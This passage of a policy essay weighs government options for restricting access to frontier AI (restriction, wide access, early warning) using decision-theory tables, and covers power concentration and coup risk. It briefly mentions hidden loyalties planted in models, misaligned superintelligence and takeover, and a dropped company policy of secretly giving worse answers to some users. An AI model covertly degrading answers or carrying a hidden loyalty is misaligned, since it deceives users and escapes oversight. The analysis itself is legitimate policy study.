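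This result comes from treating the courses as mutually exclusive, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't do. An early warning system costs little compared with the stakes, and a government can have one alongside any access policy. If its 3 points add to the others, restriction with early warning scores 33 and −7, which dominates restriction alone. The same holds for wide access. Everyone, including people who maximise expected value, should then build the warning system, but this doesn't settle the argument over access. The test is useful only when money or political attention is so limited that one measure crowds out another.

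A warning system may also be worth more than 3 points if the government can act on it. If a timely warning lets the government switch to the best course without any loss, early warning has a smaller maximum regret than restriction as long as the chance of such a warning is above about 7%. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar argument about what it calls "radical optionality", saying that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible has overwhelming reason to preserve the ability to act later. The critics of gradual regulation would answer that a warning may come when no good options are left.

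### What counts as doing nothing?

The no-harm test favours the status quo because a policy must pass in every state, while inaction passes automatically. In the table, inaction forgoes 30 points if AI becomes superintelligent, but the test doesn't count this as harm.

The result also depends on the status quo. Before June 2026, restriction would have been a new policy. If a government already restricts access and is thinking of stopping, the comparison changes. Compared with restriction, doing nothing gains 10 points if AI stays normal but loses 30 if it becomes superintelligent. In the same two cases, wide access gains 25 or loses 50, and early warning gains 13 or loses 27. All three changes fail the test, so restriction stays in place, even though the same test would have ruled it out as a new policy and the outcomes are the same. Minimax regret selects the same policy either way because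 regret doesn't depend on the starting point.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their starting point is freedom, not current government policy. They think a state owes people reasons for restricting them, so it would still have to justify an existing licensing system, however long the system had been in force. This reply answers the objection about licences fairly well, but it is less helpful for judging a failure to act, because people who die in a preventable catastrophe also lose their freedom.

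Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want resilience to become central. They also plan regular tests of whether AI can carry out open-ended research, to get early warning of self-improvement. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents produced. Such tests make it more realistic for a government to change course in time, at least on policies it can reverse.

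### Who controls access?

The table leaves out the danger that somebody abuses the restriction. The 2026 events show two versions of this danger. Under Project Glasswing, a company chose who could use its model. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but worries about a "permissioned frontier" where a few firms decide who may do research. He cites an Anthropic policy under which its product could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training rival systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski wants publicly and privately funded researchers to have an open alternative with enough computing power to work near the frontier.

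Under the government's system, the president's officials choose. Conner gives the example of an administration that, before an election, secretly names its own party's national committee as a "trusted partner" but not the other party's. It could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. The James Madison Institute points out that a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which could come to include limits on speech. Nobody has shown that the administration has done any of this, but without published rules it would be hard to detect.

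Adding a state for this danger changes the minimax-regret choice from restriction to early warning. In the new state, AI becomes superintelligent and the people controlling access use it to seize power. If restriction scores −40 there and the other courses score the same as in the first superintelligent state, restriction is 43 points behind early warning. Restriction's largest regret then rises from 25 to 43, while early warning's is 27. Restriction would be the choice again if safeguards kept the loss from abuse below 24 points.

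Conner's proposals can be read as such safeguards. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so. The government would have to disclose each use of the power, which companies could challenge in court and Congress could override. These rules might also reduce the damage if AI stays normal, since officials would find it harder to maintain a pointless restriction.

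The strictest restriction is to keep a model inside the company. Mills reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to do this with future frontier models, and whether to train new ones at all. It would stop criminals from using the models, but it wouldn't prevent the company's own mistakes. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models had already caused serious incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

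Internal use also gives a few people the exclusive access that Forethought lists as a route to a coup, so it could raise the risk of a power grab while leaving much of the takeover risk in place. Under minimax regret, restriction is the best choice in the original two-state table only if it is worth more than 28 points when AI becomes superintelligent. Someone who thinks internal use would be worth 25 points in that case should choose early warning under the same rule. Stopping training would avoid both problems, but only at the companies that stopped.

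### Measures that help the public see what is happening

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, one of the researchers behind Forethought's report on coups, describes three ways AI could concentrate power. People could use it to seize power deliberately. Automation could remove the leverage that workers and taxpayers now have over governments. AI could also make the world so confusing that nobody notices power shifting in time to resist. These processes would reinforce one another, and elections might continue while they did.

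Hadshar tentatively judges that measures to improve public knowledge are the most robust, because they help in all three cases. She suggests AI tools for checking facts and making forecasts, and more openness from companies about what their models can do and about their deals with governments. She also wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have the best AI, so that the executive isn't the only one to have it.

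She is less sure about narrower measures, since some would only move the danger from one group to another. Audits that look for secret loyalties in AI systems could stop a company from planning a coup. But a company might also hide a loyalty in its models so it could disable them if a government misused them, and audits would remove that protection. Government oversight of companies likewise makes a corporate coup harder but gives officials more power to abuse.

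Public knowledge has this problem too. Hadshar notes that a tool that helps citizens coordinate would also help people plotting a coup. A strict no-harm test would therefore reject it, along with almost anything else, since a critic can usually imagine a situation where a policy backfires. Hadshar's more practical standard is whether a measure helps across the main scenarios. But her scenarios all concern power concentration, and she also favours spreading computing power more widely, which might make a misaligned superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor concede the same about their own proposals for wider access.

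A government that limits a model to a list of trusted users could add courts, legislators and journalists, including its own critics, without opening access to everyone. Access would help them notice abuses of the system, including abuses by the officials who run it. But each added user would give thieves another target, so the list would have to stay fairly short to remain a restriction.
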